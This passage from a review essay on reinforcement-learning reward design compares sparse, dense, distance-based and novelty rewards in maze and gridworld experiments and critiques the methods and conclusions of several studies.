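An earlier abstract, *Curiouser and Curiouser* (Kosoy, Pathak and colleagues, 2019), reports the opposite. In its pilot data, performance in free exploration was correlated with finding the goal, even when the initial path was blocked. The abstract gives no figures or number of children, and the 2020 paper does not explain why the result changed. The later paper describes its experiment in more detail, but it also calls its results preliminary and leaves the question for further study.

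### Searching again after a failure

Kosoy and colleagues say they don't know why the apples did no harm in the third phase. One plausible explanation is that the children searched again. Children this age appear to search mazes fairly systematically. The researchers compared children's choices in the free-exploration experiment with depth-first search, an algorithm that follows a path until it can go no further, returns to the most recent junction with an untried branch and takes that branch. At junctions and dead ends, their choices matched the algorithm 90% of the time when they explored freely and 96% when looking for the gummy.

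Such a search needs no earlier knowledge of the maze. It finds the goal as long as any route is left, and in a maze of 50 cells it takes fewer than 100 steps, because it crosses each connection at most once in each direction. Sutton's Dyna-Q needed about 800 steps to find the alternative route in a small grid. The children may not have been following this algorithm, since any sensible search avoids revisiting places already explored. But if they searched roughly like this, they could have made up for what they had missed while following the apples.

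The search depends on remembering which places one has already tried. A child facing the same wall knows that the last attempt failed, but a greedy policy based only on the current cell has no such memory, so the agent can keep repeating a move that has just failed, as it did in the corridor.

Agents can have such a memory too. On the invisible path described earlier, agents with memory learned to use what they had discovered in the same episode. Such an agent can search again after a failure even after training, when its network no longer changes. A fixed policy is therefore a problem mainly if it has no memory, or if training never gave the agent a reason to search.

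The children also had advantages unrelated to the apples. They already knew what a wall is and what it means to look for something, and the experimenters told them to find the goal. According to the workshop slides, agents start with almost no such knowledge and do most of their exploring during training, whereas children explore mostly at test time. An agent trained in only one maze has to learn there both how to reach the goal and what to do when it can't.

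Kosoy and colleagues also argue that most exploration methods for agents are retrospective, meaning that the agent has to come across an interesting area by chance before the bonus can bring it back. This is true of many methods, but their slides list others that send an agent towards places it is uncertain about. Dyna-Q+ is an early example, because its imaginary steps let it plan a route to an action it has never tried. The difference between children and agents may therefore depend on which agent the researchers choose.

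Knowing the maze beforehand should matter more when searching takes more time or energy. In a small virtual maze, a child who takes a wrong turn loses a few seconds. In a large building, a robot could run out of power before it had tried every corridor, so a robot that had seen the other routes in training would have a clear advantage. Searching also helps only if the agent notices that something has changed, and the shortcut maze shows that an agent may not notice.

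To test the prediction about agents, researchers could compare agents that have a memory of their recent steps with agents that don't. They could first train both kinds on many other mazes, which DeepMind Lab can generate automatically, so that the agents learn what walls and goals are. They could then let the agents learn a new maze, always with a goal but with or without apples, and block the main route. If the apples slowed down only the agents without memory, it would suggest that an agent with memory can make up for narrow exploration by searching again.

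## Minecraft mazes with sparse and dense rewards in different orders

Kosoy and colleagues predicted how agents trained with apples would cope with a changed maze, but reported no results for agents. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with sparse and dense rewards in mazes they built in Minecraft. Some agents had the same kind of reward throughout, while others switched from sparse to dense or from dense to sparse early in training. The idea comes from toddlers, who explore freely at first and pursue particular goals later. The study extends a 2024 conference paper by Park, Kim and colleagues, *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the schedules and tested them on other tasks.

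### Two mazes and four schedules

In the cross maze, corridors lead from the centre to three possible goals, numbered 0 to 2. Two cake blocks mark the goal, and a curtain in the middle keeps the agent from seeing which corridor the blocks are in. In the playroom maze, the goal appears at a random place within a fixed zone, among blocks of many colours.

The agent sees each maze from its own viewpoint in 114 by 64 pixel images, and can move forward, turn left or turn right. It learns with PPO, and its neural network carries memory from one step to the next. An episode can last up to 20,000 steps, and training lasts 10 million frames.

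The sparse reward is 1 for coming within two blocks of the goal. The dense reward adds potential-based shaping, with the potential

Φ(s) = diameter of the maze − distance from s to the goal

The appendix describes something more modest than this formula suggests. The agent gets 0.001 for a step towards the goal, but only within five blocks of it, and the reward is "withdrawn" when it moves away. If each forward move covers one block, the whole approach earns at most about 0.004. The dense reward is then a few crumbs around the goal, not a trail through the maze. (A figure caption describes the rewarded area for goals 0 and 1 as starting where the agent starts, which would fit only if the corridors are very short.)

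Such small rewards can still guide a PPO agent. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages within each batch of experience, so in a batch where the agent never reaches the goal, it may learn mainly from the small rewards.

It isn't clear what "withdrawn" means. If 0.001 is subtracted from the agent's total, the reward is roughly potential-based, but if the agent merely stops receiving the reward, it can collect more by moving in loops. Even then, with the discount factor of 0.99, stepping back and forth would return at most about 0.05, compared with nearly 1 for a goal a few steps away, so reaching the goal would still be the best policy.

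Agents that switched rewards did so after 1, 2 or 3 million frames. Those that went from sparse to dense therefore spent 70–90% of their training with the dense reward, while those that went from dense to sparse spent only 10–30% with it.

### Dense rewards did no worse than sparse ones

The scores for the two mazes were:

| Test | Sparse then dense (switch at 1M / 2M / 3M) | Dense only | Sparse only | Dense then sparse (switch at 1M / 2M / 3M) |
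|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross maze, goal 0 | 75.19 / 81.90 / 75.49 | 67.32 | 64.94 | 60.57 / 62.88 / 63.96 |
| Cross maze, goal 1 | 69.65 / 77.16 / 75.39 | 69.46 | 57.82 | 55.66 / 57.31 / 51.95 |
| Cross maze, goal 2 | 63.60 / 62.86 / 57.60 | 57.54 | 57.26 | 55.15 / 57.25 / 54.47 |
| Playroom maze | 22.95 / 21.94 / 25.78 | 18.91 | 17.50 | 16.06 / 17.22 / 17.59 |

Park and colleagues don't define the score for the mazes, but it looks like a percentage, and higher is better. They give spreads such as ±0.06 next to a score of 75.19. The spreads are probably fractions, so ±0.06 would mean six percentage points.

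Starting with sparse rewards and then adding dense ones gave the highest score in every row. The best switch time differed between rows, so choosing it after seeing the results overstates the schedule's advantage. The average over all three switch times was still higher than the dense-only score, by about 10 points on goal 0 and 4 or 5 points in the other rows.

Agents trained only on dense rewards also scored higher than those trained only on sparse rewards in every row of the table. The two were practically equal on goal 2, and with about six runs per setting, only the gap of nearly 12 points on goal 1 is clearly larger than chance would produce. If dense rewards made agents generalise worse than sparse ones, the sparse-only agents should have scored higher in at least one row. The results support starting with sparse rewards if dense ones follow, but not avoiding dense rewards.

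### Which goal was new

The cross maze was meant to test whether agents can find a goal they never trained on. According to the main text, agents trained on two goals and encountered the third only at evaluation. The text describes goal 2 as the hardest and mentions generalisation to unseen goals, so a reader could easily assume that goal 2 was the unseen one.

According to the appendix, however, the two training goals were "randomly selected" and evaluation covered all three. If the choice differed between runs, every row for the cross maze mixes agents that trained on that row's goal with agents that didn't. If the choice was the same for all runs, the paper doesn't name the two goals. Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty of goal 2 partly to its smaller reward area. This explanation would make little sense if goal 2 had never appeared in training, because a smaller area of dense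 rewards can slow learning only if the agent trains on that goal. None of the rows can therefore count as a clean test on an unseen goal.

The test may also have been easier than it sounds. The mouse that ran to the corner had always found its cheese there, but an agent that trains on two goals behind a curtain can't rely on one fixed place. It therefore benefits from learning to look into a corridor and turn back if there is no cake. An agent with memory can use the same search for a third goal.

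The playroom has no separate test. The goal moves within the same zone in training and evaluation, so the score of 25.78 measures how well agents learned a varied task, not how well they adapted to a change.

### Whether early habits persist

Agents that switched from dense to sparse rewards scored below agents trained only on sparse rewards in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by less than three points. Park and colleagues suggest that the dense phase gave these agents a bias that kept them from adapting to sparse rewards later.

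Scores rose with the length of the dense phase in the playroom and on goal 0, and rose and then fell on goals 1 and 2. If early habits had lowered the scores, a longer dense phase should have lowered them further. The dense-only agents had the most time to form such habits, yet they beat every dense-then-sparse agent in every row.

A simpler explanation is that these agents trained mostly with the sparse reward and so ended up close to the agents that had only that reward, perhaps after a small setback when the reward changed. The sparse-then-dense agents also had the dense reward for much longer, so comparing the two orders partly compares how long agents had each reward. Switching halfway through training would have given both groups equal time with each reward, but all the switches came within the first third.

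The results for a simulated UR5 robot arm are also evidence against lasting habits. The arm has to reach a target that moves to a new place in each episode. With dense rewards only, it scored 64. With dense rewards for the first 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 of 25,000 episodes and sparse rewards afterwards, it scored zero every time. A lasting habit of moving towards the target would have helped. Either the agents forgot the habit or the dense phase was too short for them to learn it.

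### New wall textures

The clearest test in a changed environment uses ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooter game Doom. The agent starts in the corner of a square room with two objects, knows which one is its target and has 50 steps to reach it. In training, the walls have one of three textures. At test, they have one of three new ones. The agent gets 10 for the right object, loses 1 for the wrong one and pays a small penalty for each step. The dense version adds 5 for coming within 100 units of the target, in a room 700 units wide. (The description doesn't mention any repayment when the agent leaves this area, which potential-based shaping would require.)

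The sparse-then-dense agents did best with both the old and the new textures, so their lead at test may only mean that they had learned the task better. Park and colleagues show the results as learning curves without a table, which makes it hard to tell how much each agent's performance fell when the textures changed. The new textures were unreachable during training, so any benefit from early exploration must have been indirect.

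The 2024 paper also states that agents did worst with only the sparse reward, with both old and new textures. This would match the maze results, where dense-only agents did at least as well as sparse-only agents. But the same sentence makes this claim about LunarLander, a moon-landing task, where the paper's table shows sparse-only agents slightly ahead of dense-only agents.

### The switch time and early randomness

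Park and colleagues conclude that switching from sparse to dense rewards consistently beats the alternatives across their tasks. This is true of the best switch time for each task, but not of every switch time. In LunarLander, agents scored 169 with the latest switch, compared with 143 with sparse rewards only and 140 with dense rewards only. With the two earlier switches, they scored 139 and 63, worse than not switching.

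Results in a ViZDoom room with four objects, described in the appendix to the 2025 paper, were even more sensitive to when dense rewards began. At the middle level of difficulty, agents succeeded 57% of the time if the first dense reward arrived after 1 million updates, 78% after 2 million and 0% after 3 million. Agents given dense rewards from the start also succeeded 0% of the time.

Park and colleagues also varied how randomly the agent acted in the sparse phase. PPO and similar algorithms can include a bonus for randomness, and the researchers set its weight to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 before the first switch and to 0.01 afterwards. The agent did best with 0.1. This is some of their better evidence that early exploration matters, because the rewards were the same in all three cases. But a designer might be able to get the same benefit from randomness alone. Testing this would require giving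 agents dense rewards from the start along with a large early bonus for randomness, and the paper reports no such experiment.

### Narrower paths

Park and colleagues begin their explanation with exploration: agents with sparse rewards wander more and see more of the maze, so they have a better basis for learning when the dense rewards arrive. They support this with maps of the agents' paths in the playroom, where sparse-only and sparse-then-dense agents took varied routes, while dense-only agents took straighter, more "angular" ones.

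These maps are the study's only direct evidence that dense rewards narrowed exploration, and they are weak. Park and colleagues chose the typical paths partly by eye and didn't report how much of the maze each agent had visited, although they had recorded its coordinates. The maps also show paths from near the end of training, when the straightness of a path may just reflect how well the agent knows the way. To show that sparse rewards broadened early exploration, the maps would have to come from the first few million frames.

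If the maps reflect how widely the agents explored, the sparse-only agents saw more of the playroom than the dense-only agents but still scored slightly lower. In that case, wider exploration was not enough to help them, just as agents in the four-room grids gained less from extra coverage when their Q-values were inaccurate.

### What the network's memory shows

Park and colleagues also looked in the agent's memory for something like the mental map of Tolman's rats. This memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that the network updates at each step. They replayed one recorded walk through the playroom to saved copies of the network from different stages of training and measured the average distance between hidden states. After the switch to dense rewards, this distance fell faster than it did for dense-only agents. Park and colleagues conclude that the agent's picture of the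 maze was stabilising sooner.

But the algorithm compares hidden states at different steps of the same walk, within a single copy of the network, rather than across stages of training. A small distance means that the network's memory is similar wherever the agent stands. This could indicate an efficient summary, but a network that had lost all track of the agent's position would score zero, the lowest possible value. A better test for a map would be whether one can read the agent's position from the hidden state, and whether this works better after a sparse phase.

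### Flat minima and an agent that scored zero

The last piece of evidence concerns the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. If each setting of the network's weights is a location in a landscape, the loss is the height at that location. Training moves downhill and ends in a valley. In a wide, flat valley, small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Many researchers have associated flat valleys with better generalisation, and Park and colleagues argue that going from sparse to dense rewards leads agents into flatter valleys.

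They measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, as

sharpness = max over ε of [ L(θ + ε) − L(θ) ], where ε has length at most 0.02

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and ε for a small change to the weights. The results for the robot arm were:

| Schedule | Score | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse then dense (latest switch) | 94.15 | 0.61 |
| Dense only | 64.23 | 0.67 |
| Dense then sparse (all three switches) | 0 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
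| Sparse only | 0 | 0.09 |

All the agents that scored zero were in flatter valleys than the best agent, and the sparse-only agent was in by far the flattest. Park and colleagues explain that an agent that never finds a reward may stop changing and stay in a flat region. This is plausible, but it means that low sharpness can indicate either a good policy or no learning at all.

Among the agents with nonzero scores, the best is slightly flatter than the dense-only agent, with a sharpness of 0.61 against 0.67. The differences in sharpness are no more convincing in other tasks. In LunarLander, they are well within the spread between runs. In a pole-balancing task, the best sparse-then-dense agent had a sharpness of 0.01 and scored 14.6, while a dense-then-sparse agent with a sharpness of 0.02 scored only 1.

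The measurements are also too noisy to resolve such small differences. Sharpness can't be negative, because ε may be zero. Yet the value of 0.01 for pole-balancing has a spread of 0.15, which is impossible for half a dozen runs unless some of the estimates were negative. This may be because the researchers approximate the maximum with a single step along the gradient.

The 2024 paper also reports that the dips in the landscape became shallower after the switch mainly for sparse-then-dense agents. For the robot arm, though, these agents had the deepest dips of all four groups at the first four of five checkpoints and the shallowest only at the last.

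Researchers disagree about whether flatness predicts generalisation in neural networks generally, partly because measured sharpness can depend on how the weights are scaled. For example, a network that multiplies a positive input by two weights, a and b, gives the same outputs with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the two versions generalise equally well. But adding 0.02 to b raises the output by 2% in the first version and by 20% in the second, so the second is much sharper by a measure that uses a fixed step. Flatness may still be informative when networks are trained in the same way and have weights of similar size. Here, however, the agents' losses include their Q-values, so different rewards put the losses on different scales.

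Park and colleagues report sharpness only for the moon lander, the pole and the robot arm, not for the Minecraft mazes or the rooms with new textures, where it would have been most relevant to generalisation.

### The analogy with Tolman's rats

Park and colleagues present the maze experiments as a new version of Tolman's. They match his three groups of rats to three of their schedules:

| Tolman's rats | Schedule in the analogy | Reward in the usual sense |
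|---|---|---|
| Never found food | Sparse only | None |
| Found food at the end every day | Dense only | Sparse |
| Found food only from day 11 | Sparse then dense | None, then sparse |

Tolman's experiment compared sparse rewards with no rewards, so it isn't evidence for or against giving an agent sparse rewards before dense ones. The rats that found food at the end of the maze every day had a sparse reward, because they got it only for completing the task. None of the rats had a dense reward, such as crumbs along the way.

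The agents' early phase also differs from the rats'. From the first episode, the agents could earn a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and with up to 20,000 steps per episode, they probably did so occasionally by luck. They could learn a route from these successes, whereas the unfed rats had no food to learn from. An agent trained like the late-fed rats would first explore with no reward and then get a reward only at the goal. The agents of Menezes and colleagues match the late-fed rats much more closely.

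Park and colleagues also write that the late-fed rats outperformed the others. In the textbook account described earlier, the late-fed rats only matched those fed every day, which doesn't suggest that delaying a reward is better than giving it from the start.

### Rival schedules

No independent team appears to have repeated the Minecraft experiments, but several have tried other ways of changing rewards during training.

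The nearest relative is a study on two gridworlds in which an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the sparse task reward in place throughout and added three small bonuses whose weights changed over time. One was for any action that had an effect, one for novelty and one for being close to the goal. A "developmental" schedule moved through them in that order, as infants and adolescents supposedly do, and a reversed schedule began with closeness. In two other conditions, agents received equal bonuses throughout or none. The average returns over ten runs were:

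| Schedule | Door and key | Three rooms and key |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Effect, novelty, closeness | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness, novelty, effect | 0 | 0.628 |
| Equal bonuses throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Best schedule found by automatic search | 0.744 | 0.902 |

The developmental schedule, which saves the dense reward for last, failed completely here, probably because of the kind of bonuses used. The closeness bonus rewards the agent at every step for being near the goal, not for getting nearer, so it is not potential-based and the agent can collect it by waiting next to the goal. The bonus for having an effect rewards the agent for turning on the spot. Both bonuses end when the agent finishes the task. The failure is therefore no evidence against the schedule of Park and colleagues, but it shows that the order of rewards can't make up for rewards that encourage the agent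 to delay finishing.

The automatic search, which evolved schedules over 15 generations, gives some support for exploring first. All the schedules it found started with novelty as the strongest bonus, and the best one for each task ended with closeness. However, the gains over the task reward alone were small compared with the variation between runs, and on the three-room task the search found nothing better than its initial random candidates.

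Robot researchers have had success with rewards that start simple. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), agents first learn from a reward for the task alone, then also receive rewards for how they behave once the policy has largely settled. They did better than agents given the full reward from the start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) tested what such agents carry over from the first phase by erasing either their network weights or their stored experience at the switch, and found that the weights mattered rather than the experience. This fits the idea that early training can leave something useful in the network, although the first-phase rewards in these studies are simpler, not necessarily sparser. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) replaces the fixed switch with a second program, the teacher, which adjusts the extra rewards as the agent improves.

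A theoretical study from October 2026 recommends nearly the opposite order. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analyse an agent that chooses a single number per episode and gets a reward for landing near a target. With a dense reward, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the agent's initial distance from the target. With a sparse reward, if the distance d is measured in widths of the target, learning time in the simplest case grows roughly as

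e^(d²/2) / d²

An agent that starts six widths away needs about 100,000 times as long as one that starts three widths away. If the agent is also penalised for effort, it may settle on doing almost nothing and never reach the target. The remedy is to make the target effectively large at first, so that the agent often gets useful feedback, and to shrink it as the agent improves.

This may conflict less with the Minecraft results than it seems. In the model, more random actions enlarge the effective target, as a denser reward does, so an agent that starts with a sparse reward but acts very randomly may get enough feedback, at least in a small maze with long episodes. The model also has no maze to explore, and it describes how fast an agent learns, not how it copes with a change.

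The robot arm is harder to reconcile with the theory of Vastola and colleagues. It never succeeded with sparse rewards alone, so under that theory an initial sparse phase should have been wasted time. Yet the arm that spent its first 3,000 episodes with sparse rewards later scored 94, while the one with dense rewards from the start scored 64. Something in those early episodes seems to have helped, but neither the path maps nor the sharpness measurements show what.

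## Distance rewards in walled mazes and crafting gridworlds

According to the Minecraft study's appendix, its dense reward applied only within five blocks of the goal, where walls probably mattered little. Designers often reward closeness to the goal across the whole environment instead. They usually use straight-line distance because a program can calculate it from two sets of coordinates without a map. But this distance ignores walls, so the reward can keep an agent stuck in the wrong place throughout training.

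### A wall between the agent and the goal

Suppose a maze has three rows of five cells, and the middle row is solid wall except for a gap at its right end. The goal is at the left end of the top row, and the agent starts directly below it in the bottom row. To reach the goal, the agent has to walk four cells right, two up through the gap and four left, for a total of ten steps.

Suppose an episode that ends at the goal earns 1, and any other episode costs the agent its remaining distance from the goal:

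| Steps along the route | Final position | Straight-line reward | Shortest-path reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | −2.00 | −10 |
| 2 | Middle of the bottom row | −2.83 | −8 |
| 4 | Bottom right corner | −4.47 | −6 |
| 6 | Top right corner | −4.00 | −4 |
| 8 | Middle of the top row | −2.00 | −2 |
| 9 | Next to the goal | −1.00 | −1 |
| 10 | Goal | 1 | 1 |

With the straight-line reward, the agent has to go at least nine steps along the route to get more reward than it would by standing still. Most shorter attempts do worse, so it learns to stay by the wall. Reaching the goal still gives the highest reward, as it did in the gridworld with the misleading trail, but the agent is unlikely ever to learn this.

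With a shortest-path reward, an agent that has a route to the goal can always improve its score with a single move until it reaches the goal, because at least one neighbouring cell is a step closer. Computing these distances requires a map. A program labels the goal 0, its open neighbours 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on.

The agent itself doesn't need the map, because it doesn't use rewards after training. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) trained a navigation agent with a reward at each step for the reduction in shortest-path distance to the goal, plus 2.5 for reaching it. Without the distance term, the agent failed completely.

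A potential based on straight-line distance prevents reward loops but doesn't solve the wall problem. Without discounting, the agent in the small maze loses 2.47 in shaping rewards on its way to the bottom right corner and regains that amount only on the other side of the wall.

### Training on pairs of attempts

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, trained PPO agents with a straight-line reward like the one in the table. They mostly gave it once, at the end of the episode, rather than at many steps. This still gave the agent the same kind of guidance as a dense reward, because failed attempts scored higher the closer they ended to the goal. In their main test, the agent is a point moving through a two-dimensional maze, and it observes only its own coordinates and the goal's. With the straight-line reward, it kept going to a corridor at the top of the maze and did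 not reach the goal in any of five runs.

Their remedy, called Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts with the same policy, start and goal. Each attempt then earns more for ending far from where the other one ended. A successful attempt still earns 1, and a failed one earns

min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ))

Here s is the attempt's final position, g is the goal, ḡ is the other attempt's final position, and d is the straight-line distance.

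Suppose that in the small maze one attempt stays at the start. The other earns −2 if it also stays there and −1.24 if it ends one cell to the right, and the reward keeps rising to −0.47 in the bottom right corner. From the gap onwards it is 0, the most a failed attempt can earn, so following the reward now takes the agent out of the trap.

However, the attempt that stayed at the start also earns 0 if its partner ends in the corner. To avoid reinforcing that attempt, the method leaves whichever attempt ended closer to the goal out of training, unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended near each other. Once one attempt reaches the goal, the two distances in its partner's reward cancel out and the partner earns about 0. The reward therefore becomes the ordinary sparse reward as the agent learns the task.

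Trott and colleagues also tested a maze in which a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk around a wall. They compared their method with two ways of learning from sparse rewards. One added a curiosity bonus. The other, hindsight experience replay, trains on a failed attempt as if the place where it ended had been the goal. The number of runs, out of five, that found the goal was:

| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
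|---|---|---|
| Straight-line reward | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-line reward with Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |
| Sparse reward with curiosity bonus | 1 | 2 |
| Sparse reward with hindsight replay | 1 | 3 |

The plain straight-line distance reward did worse than both sparse-reward methods, but the sparse-reward agents had extra help, and those with hindsight replay used a different learning algorithm. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

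The same distance reward works well where nothing blocks the way. In a long straight corridor, agents trained with Sibling Rivalry learned quickly, while both sparse methods failed. In a long U-shaped maze, where nearly every position earns a lower reward than the trap, Sibling Rivalry worked only with a carefully chosen threshold for leaving out the closer attempt.

Even without walls in the way, distance rewards can stop an agent from making progress by discouraging an action the task requires. In another task, the agent moves around a 13 × 13 grid and switches pixels on or off to copy a pattern, and the distance is the number of wrong pixels. Early in training, the agent switched pixels more or less at random, which tended to make the copy worse. It soon learned to avoid switching pixels and made no further progress. In a Minecraft building task, agents stopped placing blocks within about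 1,000 episodes.

### Rewards along the shortest path

Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, compared sparse, straight-line and shortest-path rewards directly. The agent steers a ball through a maze by accelerating it. One maze has a fixed goal, and the other has two places where the goal may appear. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and continues after the ball reaches the goal. At each step the agent earns 1 if it is at the goal, and elsewhere:

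- nothing with the sparse reward;
- e^(−distance) with the straight-line reward;
- β^(D+1) with the shortest-path reward, where D is the number of cells to the goal and β is slightly below 1.

Veviurko and colleagues also varied the density of the shortest-path reward by giving it only at every second, third or fourth cell along the path. The reward still led the agent towards the goal by the right route.

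The shortest-path reward did best overall. The sparse reward gave inconsistent results because agents explored too little. The straight-line reward's performance depended heavily on the layout, and it created traps, especially in the maze with one goal. The comparison somewhat favours the shortest-path reward, because Veviurko and colleagues tuned β on the maze with one goal but used the standard straight-line reward.

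The standard algorithms, PPO and TD3, tended to get stuck when the rewarded cells were further apart, even though the rewards followed the right route. With β at 0.9 and a reward in every third cell, a ball three cells from the goal receives about 0.66 per step, while the two cells between it and the goal give no reward. For the standard algorithms, the researchers subtracted 1 from these rewards, which leaves the differences the same. The agent quickly learns to stay in a rewarded cell and then rarely reaches the next one.

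Veviurko and colleagues solved this by training agents to maximise the largest discounted reward in an episode instead of the sum. Once such an agent has collected a reward of 0.66, it gains nothing by staying, so it can move on without losing anything. Agents trained this way learned with all four spacings.

These distance rewards were not potential-based, and neither was the one in *Keeping Your Distance*. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, this makes it hard to tell whether straight-line rewards fail because of how they measure distance or because of how they pay for it. Their own experiment on the small walled and lava grids used potential-based shaping for both distances. The average success rates at the end of training were:

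| Reward | Lava, larger view | Lava, smaller view | Wall, larger view | Wall, smaller view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 76% | 71% | 100% | 96% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 71% | 97% | 93% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 89% | 98% | 68% |

On the lava grid, agents learned fastest with the shortest-path potential, whichever field of view they had, while the straight-line potential was not clearly better than the sparse reward. The difference came mainly from whether agents found the gap. With the larger view, 23% of episodes under the straight-line potential ran out of time before the agent crossed the lava line, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential. On the walled grid, agents with the sparse reward already succeeded almost every time, so shaping could improve little. The 68% is due to the three looping runs described earlier.

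Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested all these agents on 100 maps held out from training, but each agent had almost certainly met every test layout before. A straight line with one gap can cross this grid in at most 70 ways without covering the start or the goal, and each agent trained for more than 9,000 episodes, with a new random map each time.

### Rewarding novelty instead of closeness

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried leaving the goal out of the reward. They used an evolutionary algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. Each neural network in a population steers a simulated wheeled robot and gets a score after one attempt at the maze. The highest-scoring networks then produce slightly altered copies. One version of the algorithm scored each robot by its straight-line closeness to the goal at the end of the attempt. The other, called novelty search, scored it by how far its final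 position was from those of other robots in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.

The hard maze has a dead end just below the goal. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, while scoring networks by their closeness to the goal solved it in only 3. Random scores solved it in 4, so rewarding closeness was no better than choosing networks at random. On an easier maze, novelty search and the closeness score both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average and the closeness score about 56,000.

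Maps of the robots' final positions fit this explanation. With the closeness score, these positions clustered in the dead ends, whereas novelty search spread them more evenly through the maze.

Rewarding novelty helps only if the environment limits the ways to do something new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could end somewhere new just by driving off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the closeness score solved it in 2.

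Lehman and Stanley tested their robots only in the maze where they had evolved, and Trott et al. and Veviurko et al. also tested their maze agents only on the training layouts. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, moved robots that had solved the hard maze to a new one. The new maze was more than twice as wide and high, and its walls blocked the route that had worked before. Velez and Clune compared 50 networks from novelty search, 50 from the closeness score and 50 random ones.

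Before any further evolution, the networks from novelty search covered significantly more of the new maze than the random networks, but did not differ significantly from those evolved for closeness. Velez and Clune then evolved all the groups further with novelty search, looking for a goal in each of 14 places. The networks first evolved with novelty search found the goal significantly faster than the random ones in 10 of these places, but again did about as well as those first evolved for closeness.

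The closeness score had narrowed the search, yet the robots it produced explored a new maze about as well. This is evidence against the idea that rewarding closeness must worsen generalisation. However, Velez and Clune needed 306 runs with the closeness score to get 50 successful networks, and they tested only the successes. The robots from the other 256 runs, most of which probably ended in the dead end, might have done much worse. Those runs also matter to a designer who trains one agent and uses it whether or not it succeeds.

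### Crafting on an 8 × 8 grid

In a maze, the agent only has to get somewhere. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with several parts on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent sees the 5 × 5 area around it and can carry one object at a time. The tasks on the grid were:

- hunting, where the agent picks up an axe and then catches a deer;
- scavenging, where it finds food and avoids predators;
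- salad-making, where it combines lettuce and carrots;
- axe-making, where it gets wood and metal from workers in a factory and combines them.

A fifth task used a different simulator, in which the agent collects food in a continuous space.

In most of the experiments, the agent trained in one continuous run without resets, so if it got stuck in a corner, nothing moved it back to the start. Learning this way with only a sparse reward was very hard. In salad-making, these agents solved none of the test tasks, compared with 12% for agents whose training environment was regularly reset.

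Co-Reyes and colleagues compared several ways to help agents learn. All the agents received a reward of 100 for each completed task. The distance reward also subtracted 0.01 times the distance to the next object or target at every step, and added 1 for picking up an object the task required. The one-time reward added 1 the first time an agent picked up such an object and subtracted 100 for dropping it.

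The alternative, called environment shaping, makes the training environment easier at first. In the hunting task, some deer walk towards the agent, and once it has caught those, only deer that run away are left. In the axe-making task, workers are more likely to come to the agent. Some of these agents had only the sparse reward, and others also earned a reward of 1 for picking up an object. An agent acting at random in the axe-making task took 908 steps on average to earn its first sparse reward in the normal environment and 407 in the easier one. Environment shaping therefore gives the agent earlier feedback, as a dense reward does, but without rewarding anything except the task.

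Co-Reyes and colleagues trained ten agents for each method, then tested every agent in 100 randomly generated environments from the original, harder version of its task. The objects were in new arrangements, and agents from the easier environments also faced deer and workers that were less helpful than those they had met at first.

Without walls, the agents trained in easier environments did best on all the tasks, most clearly in hunting and axe-making. Co-Reyes and colleagues then added walls to the axe-making grid to make it more like a maze. The distance reward worked less well there, and environment shaping with only the sparse reward reached the highest success rate both with and without resets, though its lead over the shaped rewards was larger with resets.

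Co-Reyes and colleagues also mapped how often agents visited each cell of the walled grid at four stages of training. Without resets, the agent with the distance reward spent much of its time stuck in corners. They don't say whether they measured distance around the walls, but a straight-line measure would explain this. The agent with the one-time reward covered the grid much more evenly, as did both kinds of agent from the easier environments. With resets, coverage was more even for all the methods.

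### Lost coverage and a changed objective

The agent with the one-time reward did worse than the agents from easier environments even though it had seen most of the grid, so poor coverage can't be the main reason. Its behaviour suggests another reason. In a sample attempt at axe-making, it picked up the metal, then kept dropping it and picking it back up until its 100 steps ran out. In hunting, it picked up the axe and stood still for the rest of the episode.

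Dense rewards can therefore do harm in two ways. They may reduce the agent's coverage, so that it doesn't get the experience it needs to learn the right behaviour, even though the reward still favours that behaviour. Or they may change the agent's objective, so that it pursues something other than the task and would keep doing so however much of the environment it had seen.

One way to tell these failures apart is to ask what the agent would do if it had the correct Q-values for the reward it trained on. The agent behind the wall in the small maze would walk around to the goal, so its problem is lost coverage. An agent that can earn more from a reward loop than from the goal would still keep going round the loop.

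Novelty search, paired attempts and resets can all restore coverage, but they don't help an agent whose reward favours the wrong behaviour. More exploration may even lead it to a reward loop sooner. That agent needs a different reward, such as a potential-based one.

The experiment with resets fits this distinction. If lost coverage had been the only problem with the shaped rewards, resets should have narrowed the gap between the agents that received those rewards and the agents from easier environments. Instead, the gap grew. Resets may have helped the agents from easier environments more for other reasons, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

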